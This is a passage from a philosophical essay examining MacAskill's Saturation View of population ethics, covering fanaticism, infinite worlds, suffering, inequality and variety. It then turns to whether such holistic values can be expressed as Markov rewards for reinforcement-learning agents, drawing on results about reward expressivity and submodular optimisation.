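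The first three trades are worth making, but the fourth is not, because by then the map is so well lit that further welfare adds very little value. MacAskill thinks stopping there is more principled than ignoring every probability below some threshold, and it doesn't violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

But after the third trade, the view also implies rejecting a payoff a trillion times larger if its probability is another 0.1 per cent lower. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. They show that anyone who maximises expected value must be timid if value has an upper limit and reckless if it doesn't. They find both implausible for many kinds of goods. Timidity also makes distant events relevant to risky choices, because what already exists elsewhere affects how much room remains for improvement. A tiny reach reduces this problem only when those distant experiences are unlike ours.

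Diminishing value alone would not be enough to avoid recklessness. A reader of the Forethought newsletter asks why MacAskill uses a ceiling instead of a logarithm, which also rises more and more slowly but has no limit. With a logarithm, enough barely good experiences in the central cell, or enough copies of a single excellent experience, would outweigh any utopia. Anyone who thinks that no number of copies could be better than a sufficiently rich and varied world therefore has a reason to accept a ceiling for each type. But this doesn't explain why the ceilings for all types add up to a finite total. If the map contained infinitely many very different types, each able to contribute as much as the others, total value would have no limit and fanaticism would return.

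A person who isn't certain of the Saturation View may not escape fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if we handle uncertainty about value by maximising expected utility, any credence in a reckless theory makes us reckless. Someone with 99 per cent credence in the Saturation View and 1 per cent in the total view could still chase tiny probabilities of enormous value.

### Infinite worlds

If the universe contains infinitely many happy people, its total welfare is infinite, and neither ending world hunger nor causing a famine changes the total. If it also contains infinitely many miserable people, the total is undefined. The Saturation View gives each of these worlds a finite value, because the amount that similar lives can contribute is limited, even if there are infinitely many of them. It can also distinguish between worlds that the total view ranks equally. If a world contains infinitely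 many copies of one happy life, adding even a few happy lives of very different types makes it better by increasing its variety.

Other proposals for infinite worlds often depend on where people are. One adds up welfare within ever larger regions of space. Moving happy planets an inch closer together could then make up for adding any finite number of miserable ones, because it would increase the amount of happiness in every region. The philosopher Toby Ord instead represents infinite totals with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. MacAskill objects by describing a world whose generations have welfare +1, −2, +3, −4 and so on. The running total goes 1, −1, 2, −2, and an arbitrary mathematical choice determines whether the final value is enormously positive or enormously negative. The Saturation View doesn't need to put the generations in order.

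MacAskill concedes, however, that we may well live in an infinite universe where the whole map is already lit, so that no new joy could make the world better. One response is to accept this, on the grounds that nothing is missing once the map is complete. But then relieving someone's pain, or giving them years of happiness, might do no good at all from an impartial point of view.

MacAskill leans towards using hyperreal numbers for intensity instead. Even a region with infinite intensity then falls short of full brightness by an infinitely small amount, so a new joy makes an infinitely small improvement. The arbitrary choice that is a problem for Ord's approach affects only these tie-breaking amounts.

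The tie-breaking amounts depend heavily on what happens elsewhere, though. With φ(x) = x/(x + 1), each extra unit of intensity adds about 1/x² when x is very large. If one type has half the intensity of another, a new joy of the first type is worth four times as much as a new joy of the second, or about 2,000 times as much with the softer function and k = 10. Soft saturation makes distant lives matter less when the universe is nearly empty but far more when it is full.

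A person who gives any ordinary probability to a finite, unsaturated universe could act as though the universe were finite, because even a small chance of a finite improvement outweighs an infinitely small improvement. Their everyday choices would still matter, but only because they disregarded the hypothesis they might consider most likely.

### Was the map drawn to fit the answers?

Cosmos Institute objects that if a theorist draws the map and adjusts the distances to match his own intuitions, the function will give the results he wants. MacAskill largely accepts this description. For now, he suggests treating types, distances and reach as mathematical devices for producing a plausible axiology, and he leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could replace them. He replies that we should judge an axiology by how well its principles and implications fit our considered moral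 judgements.

That is a fair standard, and critics of the total view rely on it when they cite the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill can also argue that the view handles several problems with the same basic structure, though it needs extra assumptions to solve some of them.

| Result | What produces it |
|---|---|
| Variety can be better than copies | Diminishing value and limited reach |
| Some utopias are better than every barely good world | Low-welfare confinement |
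| No fanaticism, and a finite value for infinite worlds | A ceiling on φ and a finite total for the caps |
| Distant people seldom affect our choices | Tiny reach and soft saturation |

The ceiling serves two purposes, which counts in the view's favour. But if our only reason to accept confinement is that the Repugnant Conclusion seems false, then avoiding that conclusion is not further evidence for the view. MacAskill's judgement about a future with nothing wonderful in it gives independent support, but only for the weak form of confinement, not for the much smaller region needed to protect a utopia of ordinary size.

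The adjustable map also makes the view hard to apply to new cases. On the nine-cell grid, 14 units of purple welfare had a value of 4.2, while a mixture of 8 units of red and 6 of purple had a value of 4. If each experience reached only its own cell, the mixture would be better, by about 1.75 to 0.93. The ranking reverses even though the experiences and their welfare are the same. We can choose the reach to match a firm judgement about which world is better, but if we have no such judgement, we can't use the formula to rank the worlds until somebody decides how far an experience reaches.

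Mill's case for experiments in living, which Cosmos Institute takes up, also counts against drawing the map in advance. MacAskill could assign probabilities to different versions of the map and maximise expected value across them, but someone would still have to estimate the similarity and value of experiences that no one has ever had.

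## How should a variety-based view treat suffering and inequality?

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against the Saturation View comes from worlds with a great deal of suffering. His formula counts good and bad experiences separately, so bad experiences, like good ones, count for less as similar ones accumulate. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) had already objected to views on which the value of extra lives diminishes. He thought such a view can't plausibly apply to bad lives, because the badness of more suffering never declines, but that we can't plausibly restrict it to good lives either.

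### Three ways to count suffering

Forethought's essay lists three options for suffering. It could add up without limit, as on the total view, or it could have a limit, either as large as the limit on good or larger.

On the nine-cell grid, the best possible world is worth just under 9. In this example, the first option subtracts 1 for each unit of suffering. The second subtracts x/(1 + x) from a cell with suffering of intensity x, as in the previous section. The third subtracts x/(1 + x/100), which starts at the same rate but can approach 100 per cell. All the suffering in the last three rows of the table is of the red type, which spreads over four cells.

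| | No limit | Same limit as good | Limit 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that suffering of every type can subtract | unlimited | 9 | 900 |
| Loss from the first 4,000 units | 4,000 | 3.996 | 364 |
| Loss from the next 4,000 units | 4,000 | 0.002 | 17 |
| Amount that cancels the best possible world | 9 | no amount is enough | 9.2 |

If there is no limit on how much suffering can count, mild discomforts can outweigh any utopia, since 9,000 experiences at −0.001 would cancel the best possible world. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, discussed an earlier version of this option, on which the quantity of happiness in any one period has limited value. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, explain why he rejected it. Suppose an enormous number of future people all live in the same century, and all but one in ten billion have wonderful lives. On this view,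 the value of their happiness reaches its limit while the suffering keeps adding up, so the future is very bad. If the same lives were spread over ten billion centuries, the future would be very good. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion.

Beard and Kaczmarek add that a similar problem arises without any difference in timing. Suppose a planet contains 800 units of joy, spread equally over the eight outer types, and 1 unit of suffering. On the nine-cell grid, one such planet is worth about 7.9, but ten of them together are worth about −1.

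The first option also brings back fanaticism. Suppose we must choose between a million units of suffering for certain and a utopia with a one-in-a-trillion chance of also containing 2 × 10²¹ mild discomforts, each with a value of −0.001. The discomforts lower the gamble's expected value by 2 million, so under the first option we should choose the certain suffering. MacAskill thinks accepting such results would undermine much of the reason for adopting the Saturation View.

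The second option avoids them, but it makes a utopia containing unlimited red torture worth about 5. It also makes a coin toss between the best and worst possible worlds about as good as an empty world, though most people would surely refuse that toss.

MacAskill finds it natural to think that the worst world is further below zero than the best world is above it, as on the third option. If the limit on suffering is 100 times the limit on good, a gamble between the two worlds is better than nothing only if the chance of the worst is below about 1 per cent. This asymmetry commits the view to a weak form of lexical-threshold negative utilitarianism, because no amount of good can make up for a large and varied enough population of suffering lives. MacAskill isn't sure whether that is a problem, but the last row of the table shows that a very high limit can have almost the same effect as no limit.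 A realistic map would have much higher limits on both sides, but if the limit on suffering were far higher than the limit on good, a small fraction of the possible suffering would still outweigh every utopia.

### Cheap suffering

Limiting the badness of suffering makes further suffering cheap. Suppose the second option is right and a world already contains 4,000 units of red suffering, which gives each of four cells a negative intensity of 1,000. Adding another 4,000 units lowers the world's value by

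4 × (2,000/2,001 − 1,000/1,001) ≈ 0.002.

A single barely good life at welfare 0.005 fills the empty centre and raises the value by 0.005/1.005, or about 0.005. Adding both this life and the extra suffering therefore counts as an improvement. This would hold even if the added suffering were a million times greater, because red suffering can never subtract more than 4 and the first 4,000 units have already subtracted 3.996, so more suffering can subtract at most another 0.004.

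Tobias Häberli, commenting on Forethought's announcement of the view, objects that torture is just as bad for its victim even if others have already suffered similar torture. MacAskill could agree but deny that the additional torture makes the world much worse. But then someone who decided whether to permit the torture based on its effect on the world's value would give the victim's agony almost no weight.

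MacAskill's main reply is that every view with a lower limit on value has a similar implication if we also maximise expected value. In his example, you think the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or already full of suffering. You can do nothing or take an action that adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it is full. On such a view you should act, because value in the full universe is already so close to its lower limit that the trillion lives subtract almost nothing.

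This shows that the difficulty isn't specific to variety-based views, but the two cases differ somewhat. Consider a rule that adds up all welfare, good and bad, into a total T and sets V = T/(1 + |T|). This rule never favors adding 4,000 units of suffering and one mild pleasure to a world we know about, because doing so lowers T. It does favor the gamble. If the full universe has a total of −4,000, the extra suffering lowers V by about 0.0001 there, while the mild pleasure raises V by about 0.005 in the empty universe. The Saturation View favors the addition even when we know that we are adding the suffering, because it limits good and bad separately. Anyone who finds this worse than favoring the gamble has a reason to prefer a limit on the total, though a rule based only on the total can't value variety.

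MacAskill thinks we have to accept fanaticism, give up maximising expected value, or accept that adding suffering sometimes barely lowers a world's value. He hopes to make such cases rare by setting the limit on suffering astronomically high and using soft saturation. Raising the limit helps. With the limit from the second option, once a world holds about 1,600 units of red suffering, doubling that suffering lowers value by less than the mild pleasure adds. With the limit from the third, that point comes at about 16 million units. Soft saturation also delays the problem, but makes it more severe when it occurs. With the softer function from the previous section and k = 10, raising a cell's negative intensity from 10 to 11 subtracts less than 10⁻¹¹, compared with about 0.008 on the ordinary function.

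MacAskill adds that our intuitions may be unreliable when the numbers are astronomical. Häberli answers that the Repugnant Conclusion also depends on enormous populations. If our reaction to it counts against the total view, our reaction to giving suffering so little weight should count against the Saturation View. The numbers may also be realistic, if the universe is infinite and the map is already saturated.

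In the discussion of MacAskill's replies to Forethought readers, a commenter concludes that the suffering of animals on factory farms matters less than many people assume. This would follow if the animals' experiences were very alike and saturation began early. But MacAskill suggests that saturation begins late, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow unless similar suffering elsewhere has already brought the total close to saturation.

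### Varied and uniform hells

In Diverse Hell, Satan tortures an enormous number of people, each in a different way, and some suffer slightly more than others. In Uniform Hell, the same number of people are exact copies of the person who suffers most in Diverse Hell. MacAskill has a weak intuition that Diverse Hell is worse, and this intuition is one of his reasons for not treating the badness of suffering as a simple sum.

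Traditional pictures of hell offer him mixed support. Dante's *Inferno* and the Buddhist Naraka contain many different torments, though partly because each punishment has to fit a sin. Sisyphus's punishment, by contrast, is terrible because it never varies.

The second option makes Diverse Hell much worse than Uniform Hell. If Uniform Hell contains 8,000 units of red suffering, it is worth about −4. If Diverse Hell contains 7,900 units, spread equally over the eight outer types, it is worth about −9. If Satan instead gave everyone in Diverse Hell the single worst torment, nobody would suffer less and almost everyone would suffer more, yet the world's badness would fall by more than half. Thornley objected that Variety makes some people's lives slightly less wonderful for the sake of a pattern. Accepting worse torture for the sake of a pattern is much harder than giving up MacAskill's weak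 intuition.

In his replies to comments on the Forethought essay, MacAskill offers a way to drop the claim that variety makes suffering worse. The view could recognise many types of good experience but only one type of bad experience, so that all suffering affects the whole map equally. Diverse Hell would then be no worse than a uniform hell with the same amount of suffering, and whichever hell contained more suffering would be worse.

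But this makes it more common for added suffering to subtract little value. Suppose again that a world contains 4,000 units of red suffering, and we add 4,000 units of the type in the opposite corner. If the two are different types, the addition subtracts about 3, because it reaches three new cells. If all suffering is one type and spreads evenly over the nine cells, the addition subtracts about 0.01. MacAskill could no longer say that added suffering matters little only among near-copies, since a distant civilisation's grief could make toothache on Earth matter less.

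### Views on which reducing suffering comes first

Some philosophers reject the assumption that joy can make up for suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) explores views, often with Buddhist or Epicurean roots, on which nothing has positive value of its own. Good things matter through their relations to other things, for example when friendship relieves loneliness. Variety among joys would then be worth having only where it helped to prevent or relieve something bad. Adding a mild pleasure could not justify adding torture, because the pleasure would have no independent value to offset it.

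A defender of such a view still has reason not to let suffering saturate. If it did, preventing one unusual ache could matter more than preventing a thousand cases of a common torture. Letting all suffering add up avoids this, but leads to the opposite extreme in the planets example, where even a single unit of suffering makes a planet with 800 units of joy worse than an empty one.

Others allow that joy has value but doubt that it can outweigh the worst suffering. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* argues that trade-offs between happiness and suffering are especially relevant to MacAskill's earlier defence of creating happy people. It notes that MacAskill regards the Very Repugnant Conclusion as the strongest objection to the view he favours. The Saturation View avoids that conclusion, but such critics would be unlikely to accept a utopia with unlimited red torture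 as a good world. If their concern is with extreme suffering, the first option would not suit them either, because it lets enough mild discomforts outweigh a smaller number of agonies.

### People with unusual lives

Variety can also affect which living people we should help. Suppose the view counts whole lives, and each kind of life contributes to only one cell of its own. A hundred people live much the same life at welfare 1, while one person lives a very unusual life at welfare 2. Giving 10 units of welfare to one of the hundred raises the value of the world by 110/111 − 100/101, or about 0.0009. Giving 1 unit to the unusual person, who is already better off, raises it by 3/4 − 2/3, or about 0.083, which is more than ninety times as much.

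This is a major reason why MacAskill leans towards counting experiences instead. A hermit and an office worker can both enjoy a meal or recover from a headache, and relieving the same kind of headache has the same value whoever has it. If we count experiences, having an unusual life doesn't give someone a general claim to priority.

Counting experiences separately has two drawbacks. It leads to the rollercoaster version of the Repugnant Conclusion, and it ignores the order of events, which matters if Velleman is right that later events can redeem earlier ones. MacAskill mentions a two-stage alternative that combines experiences into lives and then lives into a world, using the same kind of formula both times. But the second stage would again give unusual lives an advantage.

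Counting experiences doesn't entirely remove the unfairness either. If pains come in types, a rare pain can count for more than a worse but common one, so a doctor with a single dose of medicine might have to give it to the patient with the rare condition. Soft saturation makes this unfairness negligible in today's population, and would do the same for any unfairness that favors unusual lives. But the problem would return in the vast populations for which MacAskill designed the view.

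### Inequality

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a related worry about a world where a billion people have equal, moderately good lives and there are some extra resources to distribute. The Saturation View seems to favour giving all of those resources to one person, because the world already contains so many moderately good lives but no "wealthy tycoon".

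MacAskill agrees that this can happen, but only if the money changes what the person's life is like, since welfare is not part of an experience's type. He claims that inequality is never good if variety stays the same. It is neutral if each extra unit of welfare adds the same intensity however well off someone is, and bad if it adds less the better off they are, as on a prioritarian view.

That is true among experiences of the same type, but not in general. Suppose a world contains a hundred red experiences and one turquoise experience, in opposite corners of the grid, all at welfare 5. If one red experience falls to 1 and the turquoise one rises to 8, with every experience keeping its type, total welfare falls and inequality rises. But the world's value rises from about 5.63 to 5.97, because the turquoise corner was still dim. The value also rises, from about 5.01 to 5.17, if intensity depends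 on the square root of welfare, which gives priority to the worse off.

This also contradicts a principle that MacAskill says the nine-cell version satisfies. The principle is that if two worlds contain the same experiences of the same types, the one with higher average welfare and more equality is better. He could repair the principle by also requiring each type's total welfare to stay in the same proportion, so that "variety" includes how evenly welfare is spread over the map. But Buterin's objection would then apply to people whose experiences are already unusual, even if they never become tycoons.

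MacAskill compares the conflict to one between equality and art. Someone who thinks great art has final value may prefer an unequal world with it to an equal world without it. The comparison fits Buterin's original case, where the money creates a new kind of life. In the turquoise case, the inequality only makes an existing experience more intense.

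## Can a learning agent be given a value that belongs to a whole history?

The Saturation View, the average view and other holistic rules evaluate a complete world at once, but an AI system that learns by trial and error usually receives its score one step at a time. In reinforcement learning, the learner, or agent, repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to maximize the average total reward. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 0.37.

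In the standard setup the reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on what the agent has just observed and done. Such a reward seems unable to capture a value that belongs to a whole history, the full sequence of what the agent observes and does. In Leibniz's example, a second copy of Virgil adds little to a library that already has one, but a Markov reward for acquiring a copy is the same every time.

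Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, nevertheless proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a reward. If this claim, known as the reward hypothesis, is true, then any holistic value that can be a goal must be expressible in this form.

### What rational preferences guarantee

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They represent a goal as a ranking of histories, and of gambles between histories, without reference to any particular environment. They then assume the four standard axioms of expected utility theory:

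- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: giving two gambles the same chance of turning into some third gamble does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

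John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies all four axioms exactly when it follows the expected value of some utility function u, which gives each history a number.

These axioms allow holism, because u can be any function of the history. For example, u can count the kinds of life that have existed, or depend on whether the end of a story redeems its beginning. Since a history includes any coin toss, even Diamond's preference for tossing a coin can satisfy all four axioms.

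Variety does conflict with the axioms if designers treat it as a constraint. Suppose they want to maximize expected welfare while keeping the expected number of kinds of life at two or more. One of three possible futures, R, has three kinds of life but a total welfare of 0.

| Option | Expected welfare | Expected kinds of life |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 |
| Q | 5 | 3 |
| Even chance of P or R | 5 | 2 |
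| Even chance of Q or R | 2.5 | 3 |

Q is better than P, because P breaks the constraint. But a fifty-fifty gamble between P and R is better than one between Q and R, because both gambles meet the constraint and the first offers more welfare. This violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such constraints can also violate continuity. Designers can avoid the problem by including variety in u and trading it off against welfare at some rate.

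### The extra axiom

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the history that begins with step t and continues with A. In terms of utility, the axiom requires each step t to have a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

A first step may shrink the difference in value between two continuations, but it can't reverse or enlarge the difference, or create one where there was none.

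Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as a claim about gambles. When γ(t) = 1, it implies that an even chance of t·A or B is as good as an even chance of t·B or A. Each of t, A and B is as likely to occur in one gamble as in the other. The gambles differ only in whether A or B follows t, so anyone who accepts the axiom must deny that it matters which things occur together.

The step from this axiom to a sum of rewards is short. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t by itself. Then

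u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A).

Applying this to each step in turn expresses the utility of a history as a discounted sum of rewards, one per step. Conversely, every ranking given by such a sum satisfies all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

Variety breaks the fifth axiom in the simplest possible case. Let u be the number of distinct kinds of thing an agent has seen, and let A and B be steps in which it sees something of kind A or of kind B. Each is worth 1 alone. Putting A before A gives a history worth 1, and putting A before B gives one worth 2. The axiom would therefore require

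1 − 2 = γ · (1 − 1), or −1 = γ · 0,

which no value of γ can satisfy. In terms of gambles with γ = 1, an even chance of "A, then A" or B has an expected utility of 1, while an even chance of "A, then B" or A has an expected utility of 1.5.

Velleman's politician violates the axiom in the same way. If winning office and winning the lottery are equally good by themselves, the axiom implies that they are equally good after years of struggle. A simple preference for rising welfare is easier to accommodate. Suppose a period at welfare 8 reduces the weight of whatever follows to 0.9, while a period at 2 leaves it unchanged. Then 2 followed by 8 is worth 10, and 8 followed by 2 is worth 9.8. But under this scheme a good period also makes later good periods count for less, which doesn't follow from the idea that improvement matters.

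A person who values variety is not irrational, since ranking histories by the expected number of kinds satisfies all four standard axioms. They reject the fifth axiom, which is very close to separability. Bowling and colleagues show that, apart from the range of values γ can take, this axiom is equivalent to an earlier condition from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, on which A is at least as good as B exactly when t·A is at least as good as t·B. This is Carlson's monotonicity condition with the steps of a history as the parts, and Chisholm's example of the two paintings violates it for the same reason that valuing variety does.

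### Memory as the remedy

Designers can still turn any history-based utility into rewards. They reward each step by the amount it adds to the total:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h is the history so far and h·t is that history with t added at the end. If an agent sees A, B, A and C in that order, its rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1, which add up to the three kinds it has seen. With this change, the four standard axioms are enough to make the reward hypothesis true. The discount has to stay at 1, though. At γ = 0.99, an agent would choose one new kind now over two new kinds in 100 steps' time, because those are worth only about 0.73.

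The reward is no longer Markov because it depends on what has already happened, which the agent or its designers must record. For 20 kinds, the record needs only 20 yes-or-no entries, but it has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible states, and the best action may differ in each. If the agent can also be in any of 100 places, there are about 105 million combinations of place and record. A learning method that keeps a separate estimate for every combination must visit them all, and each further kind doubles their number.

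Counting kinds is an easy case because the agent can forget the order of events and how often each kind occurred. If utility depended on both, the agent would have to distinguish about 10²⁶ histories after 20 steps. The Saturation View falls in between, since the agent can ignore order but must track how strongly earlier experiences have lit each region.

A neural network can take the record's 20 entries as inputs and apply what it learns about one combination to similar ones, so it doesn't have to learn about each state of the record separately. This makes learning feasible in practice, but unlike simpler methods, the network isn't guaranteed to eventually find the best policy.

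The agent's own observations may also leave out things that affect the value of a history. Variety across a civilisation, for example, depends on lives that the agent never encounters. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to rewards that depend on the designer's observations instead of the agent's. This helps if the designer sees more than the agent, but not with lives that neither can observe, such as those in a distant galaxy.

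### Other goals that Markov rewards cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that a Markov reward can't express even the smallest demand for variety, that an agent do different things on two occasions. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and paints each one red or blue, and its designer wants the rooms to have different colours, in either order. Both acceptable policies, red-blue and blue-red, must then earn the highest possible total, M. Between them they collect all four rewards, one for each colour in each room, so those rewards add up to 2M. Red-red and blue-blue collect the same four rewards between them, so their totals also add up to 2M. Since neither can earn more than M, each earns exactly M, and the agent has no reason to avoid painting both rooms the same colour.

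A similar result holds for an agent that may move across a grid in any direction as long as it never turns. Abel and colleagues give an efficient test that either finds a suitable Markov reward for a given task and environment or shows that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. A Markov reward could single out the acceptable policies less often when those policies differed more from one another, though they caution that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

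These impossibility results depend on what it means to express a goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that for any policy that always responds to the same situation in the same way, some Markov reward makes that policy the best. They consider this too weak a standard. Training in complex environments seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the inferior ones correctly. A designer who already knew what the agent should do in every situation would also have little reason to train it.

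On the stricter standard, Skalse and Abate prove three limits. The first is that a single Markov reward can reproduce a goal that combines several rewards, such as the welfare of several people, only if the goal ranks policies by a weighted sum. They compare this with Harsanyi's theorem, a similar result about the overall good. Suppose an agent can give one unit of welfare at each step to either Ann or Bob, and the goal is to maximize the lower of their two expected totals. The right choice may depend on who has received more so far, which a Markov reward doesn't record.

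A risk-averse designer might want to rank gambles by the expected square root of the total reward, as some prioritarians do with welfare. The second limit Skalse and Abate prove is that no Markov reward yields the square root of another reward's total, or any other curved function of it, across all possible histories. This holds at least when γ is 0.5 or more, as it nearly always is. So designers can't put a ceiling on total value, the usual remedy for fanaticism, just by choosing different rewards for each step. They can sometimes do this for a particular environment, but they would need to know that environment in detail, and the reward might fail elsewhere.

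The third limit concerns goals about what an agent could do rather than what it does. One example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. In any single environment, some Markov reward matches this goal, but no single Markov reward matches it in every environment, because the places from which the agent can return vary. MacAskill's viatopia seems to involve this type of goal, since part of its value lies in the futures it keeps reachable.

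Designers have other ways to state an objective. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 such formalisms. A reward machine adds a finite memory that changes the reward rule as events unfold. It can count 20 kinds, but it needs 2²⁰ internal states to do so, which moves the computational burden without reducing it. Linear temporal logic describes a goal with formulas such as "A happens eventually, and so does B". A formula is either true or false of a history, so it can specify that all 20 kinds must occur but can't be used to give partial credit for 19. Assigning a number to each complete history can capture every u, but the resulting objective is generally intractable to optimise. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both more expressive than the rest and straightforward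 to optimise with current methods. Reward machines and temporal logic, for example, can each express goals that the other can't.

### Diminishing returns and the greedy method

Being able to state an objective is no use if nobody can find actions that score well on it. Much depends on how the parts of the whole affect one another. A value function F on sets is submodular if adding an item never helps more when the set is already larger. Formally, whenever S is contained in T and x is in neither,

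F(S with x) − F(S) ≥ F(T with x) − F(T).

The number of distinct kinds is submodular, because a new item adds 1 if its kind is missing and 0 otherwise, and a larger set is missing fewer kinds. Value can also be submodular when returns diminish more gradually. If n items of the same kind are worth √n, the first adds 1, the second about 0.41 and the third about 0.32, while the first item of another kind still adds 1. The same holds when an item counts partly towards several kinds, because each kind's total value rises along a flattening curve and a larger set starts further along it. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) gives the general rules. Applying a rising, flattening curve to a submodular function that never falls as items are added produces another submodular function, and so does adding submodular functions together.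 The part of the Saturation View that deals with good experiences is therefore submodular.

Finding the best set of k items is hard even for submodular functions, because the number of possible sets grows quickly. But a simple greedy method, which repeatedly picks whichever item adds most, does well. Suppose a civilisation can settle two of three planets and wants to support as many kinds of life as possible. Planet P would support kinds 1, 2 and 3, Q would support 4, 5 and 6, and R would support 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy method picks R first, and then either of the others adds only one new kind, for a total of five. The best choice is P and Q, which support six.

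For any submodular function that starts at 0 and never falls as items are added, k greedy picks achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of k items. At any stage, adding all the items of the best set would close the gap between the current value and the best set's value. By submodularity, the items' separate contributions add up to at least their joint contribution, so at least one item would close 1/k or more of the gap by itself. The greedy method's next pick does at least as well. After k picks, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%. With two picks, the guarantee is 75%, and greedy choice achieves 83% in the planets example.

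No efficient method can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible value for all such problems. An efficient, or polynomial-time, method is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The guarantee is lower if adding an item can make the set worse. According to Dutta and colleagues, the best known method for choosing a limited number of items then achieves about 40%, and no efficient method can guarantee more than about 48%. These percentages assume that value is never negative. If a future can contain enough suffering to be worse than nothing, a guaranteed share of the best possible value may mean very little.

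### When the agent has to travel

Choosing items from a list is easier than acting in the world, where each action limits what the agent can do next. Suppose an explorer has food for ten days. She can find one new species a day nearby for three days, or walk for seven days through empty desert to a valley where she can find ten a day. If she always goes for the nearest new species, she finds three and runs out of food just as she reaches the valley. If she leaves for the valley at once, she has three days there and finds 30.

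Planning ahead solves this case, and it takes little computation when rewards are additive. The planner can work backwards from the last day because the value of the remaining days doesn't depend on what the explorer has already found. With diminishing returns, that value does depend on earlier finds, so the planner may have to solve the rest of the journey again for every possible set of them, which requires the same table of 2²⁰ records that made learning demanding.

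Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) prove in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed percentage of the best achievable value in every environment, even if chance plays no part. Their proof starts from a route-planning problem already known to be this hard, in which a traveller with a limited budget tries to collect as much submodular value as possible. If a standard conjecture in the theory of computation is true, as the proof assumes, the limit applies to any efficient algorithm, including those a future AI system might devise. But the limit concerns the hardest environments, and a capable system might still find excellent plans in the ones it faces.

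Prajapat and colleagues also identify two cases with better guarantees. If the agent can nearly always go straight to whichever situation it chooses, 1 − 1/e is achievable again. The other case depends on curvature, a number c between 0 and 1 that measures how far the function is from additive. If every item still adds at least 70% of its stand-alone value when it comes last, c is at most 0.3, and their method achieves at least 1 − c, or 70%, of the best possible value. This guarantee weakens as variety matters more. When u is the number of distinct kinds, a repeated item adds nothing, so c is 1 and the guarantee falls to zero.

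In simulations, the method did much better than these limits might suggest. It rewards each step for what that step adds to the total. Prajapat and colleagues compared it with standard training, which rewards each situation for its stand-alone value. In one test, a drone had to survey gorilla nests in a sanctuary. After standard training, it found one area dense with nests and stayed there, whereas after training with the new method it covered many areas. A simulated four-legged robot, rewarded for covering ground, learned to stand still under standard training and to explore under the new method.

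In the drone test, an agent that responded only to its current situation did about as well as one that could use its whole history. If nothing is random and the starting point is fixed, an agent without memory can in principle always match one with full memory by following a timetable, such as doing one thing at step 5 and another at step 50. But the right timetable can be hard to find. In a building with two rooms joined by a corridor, the agent without memory explored mainly one room, while the agent with memory learned to visit both.

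Later work has tried to reduce the computation needed for training. In *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph*, Anand, Banerjee and Ali (2025) discard situations that add little beyond those already kept, and report higher rewards than earlier methods achieved. They restate the limit that Prajapat and colleagues proved, and their method does not remove it.

### Parts that enhance one another

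Many organic unities work the other way. For Moore, a beautiful object and the consciousness of it have little value apart but a great deal together. Friendship is similar, since a second person adds more value to the world if the first is there to befriend. A function is supermodular if a new item always adds at least as much to a set as it would to any subset of that set. The formula that sums everyone's welfare and adds a value for each pair of friends is supermodular if no relationship has negative value.

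In *Global Reinforcement Learning*, De Santi, Prajapat and Krause (2024) study rewards for whole histories that include both patterns. This class is broad because every function on sets is the sum of a submodular part and a supermodular part. Their method starts with some policy and builds an additive reward that never exceeds the true value of a history and equals it for the histories that policy produces. It then solves the ordinary reinforcement learning problem with this reward and repeats from the new policy.

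They prove guarantees for the first round. The curvature of a supermodular function measures how much more value an item can add when it comes last than when it is alone. It is 0 for an additive function and 1 if some item is worthless alone.

| Curvature | Guaranteed share, diminishing returns | Guaranteed share, mutual enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 55% |
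| 0.3 | 70% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 50% | none |

Even modest relationships can remove most of the second guarantee. If two people's lives are worth 8 each and their friendship is worth 3, the second person adds 11 instead of 8. The curvature is then 1 − 8/11, or about 0.27, and the guarantee is about 35%. If each person could have ten such friends, the curvature would be about 0.79, and there would be no guarantee.

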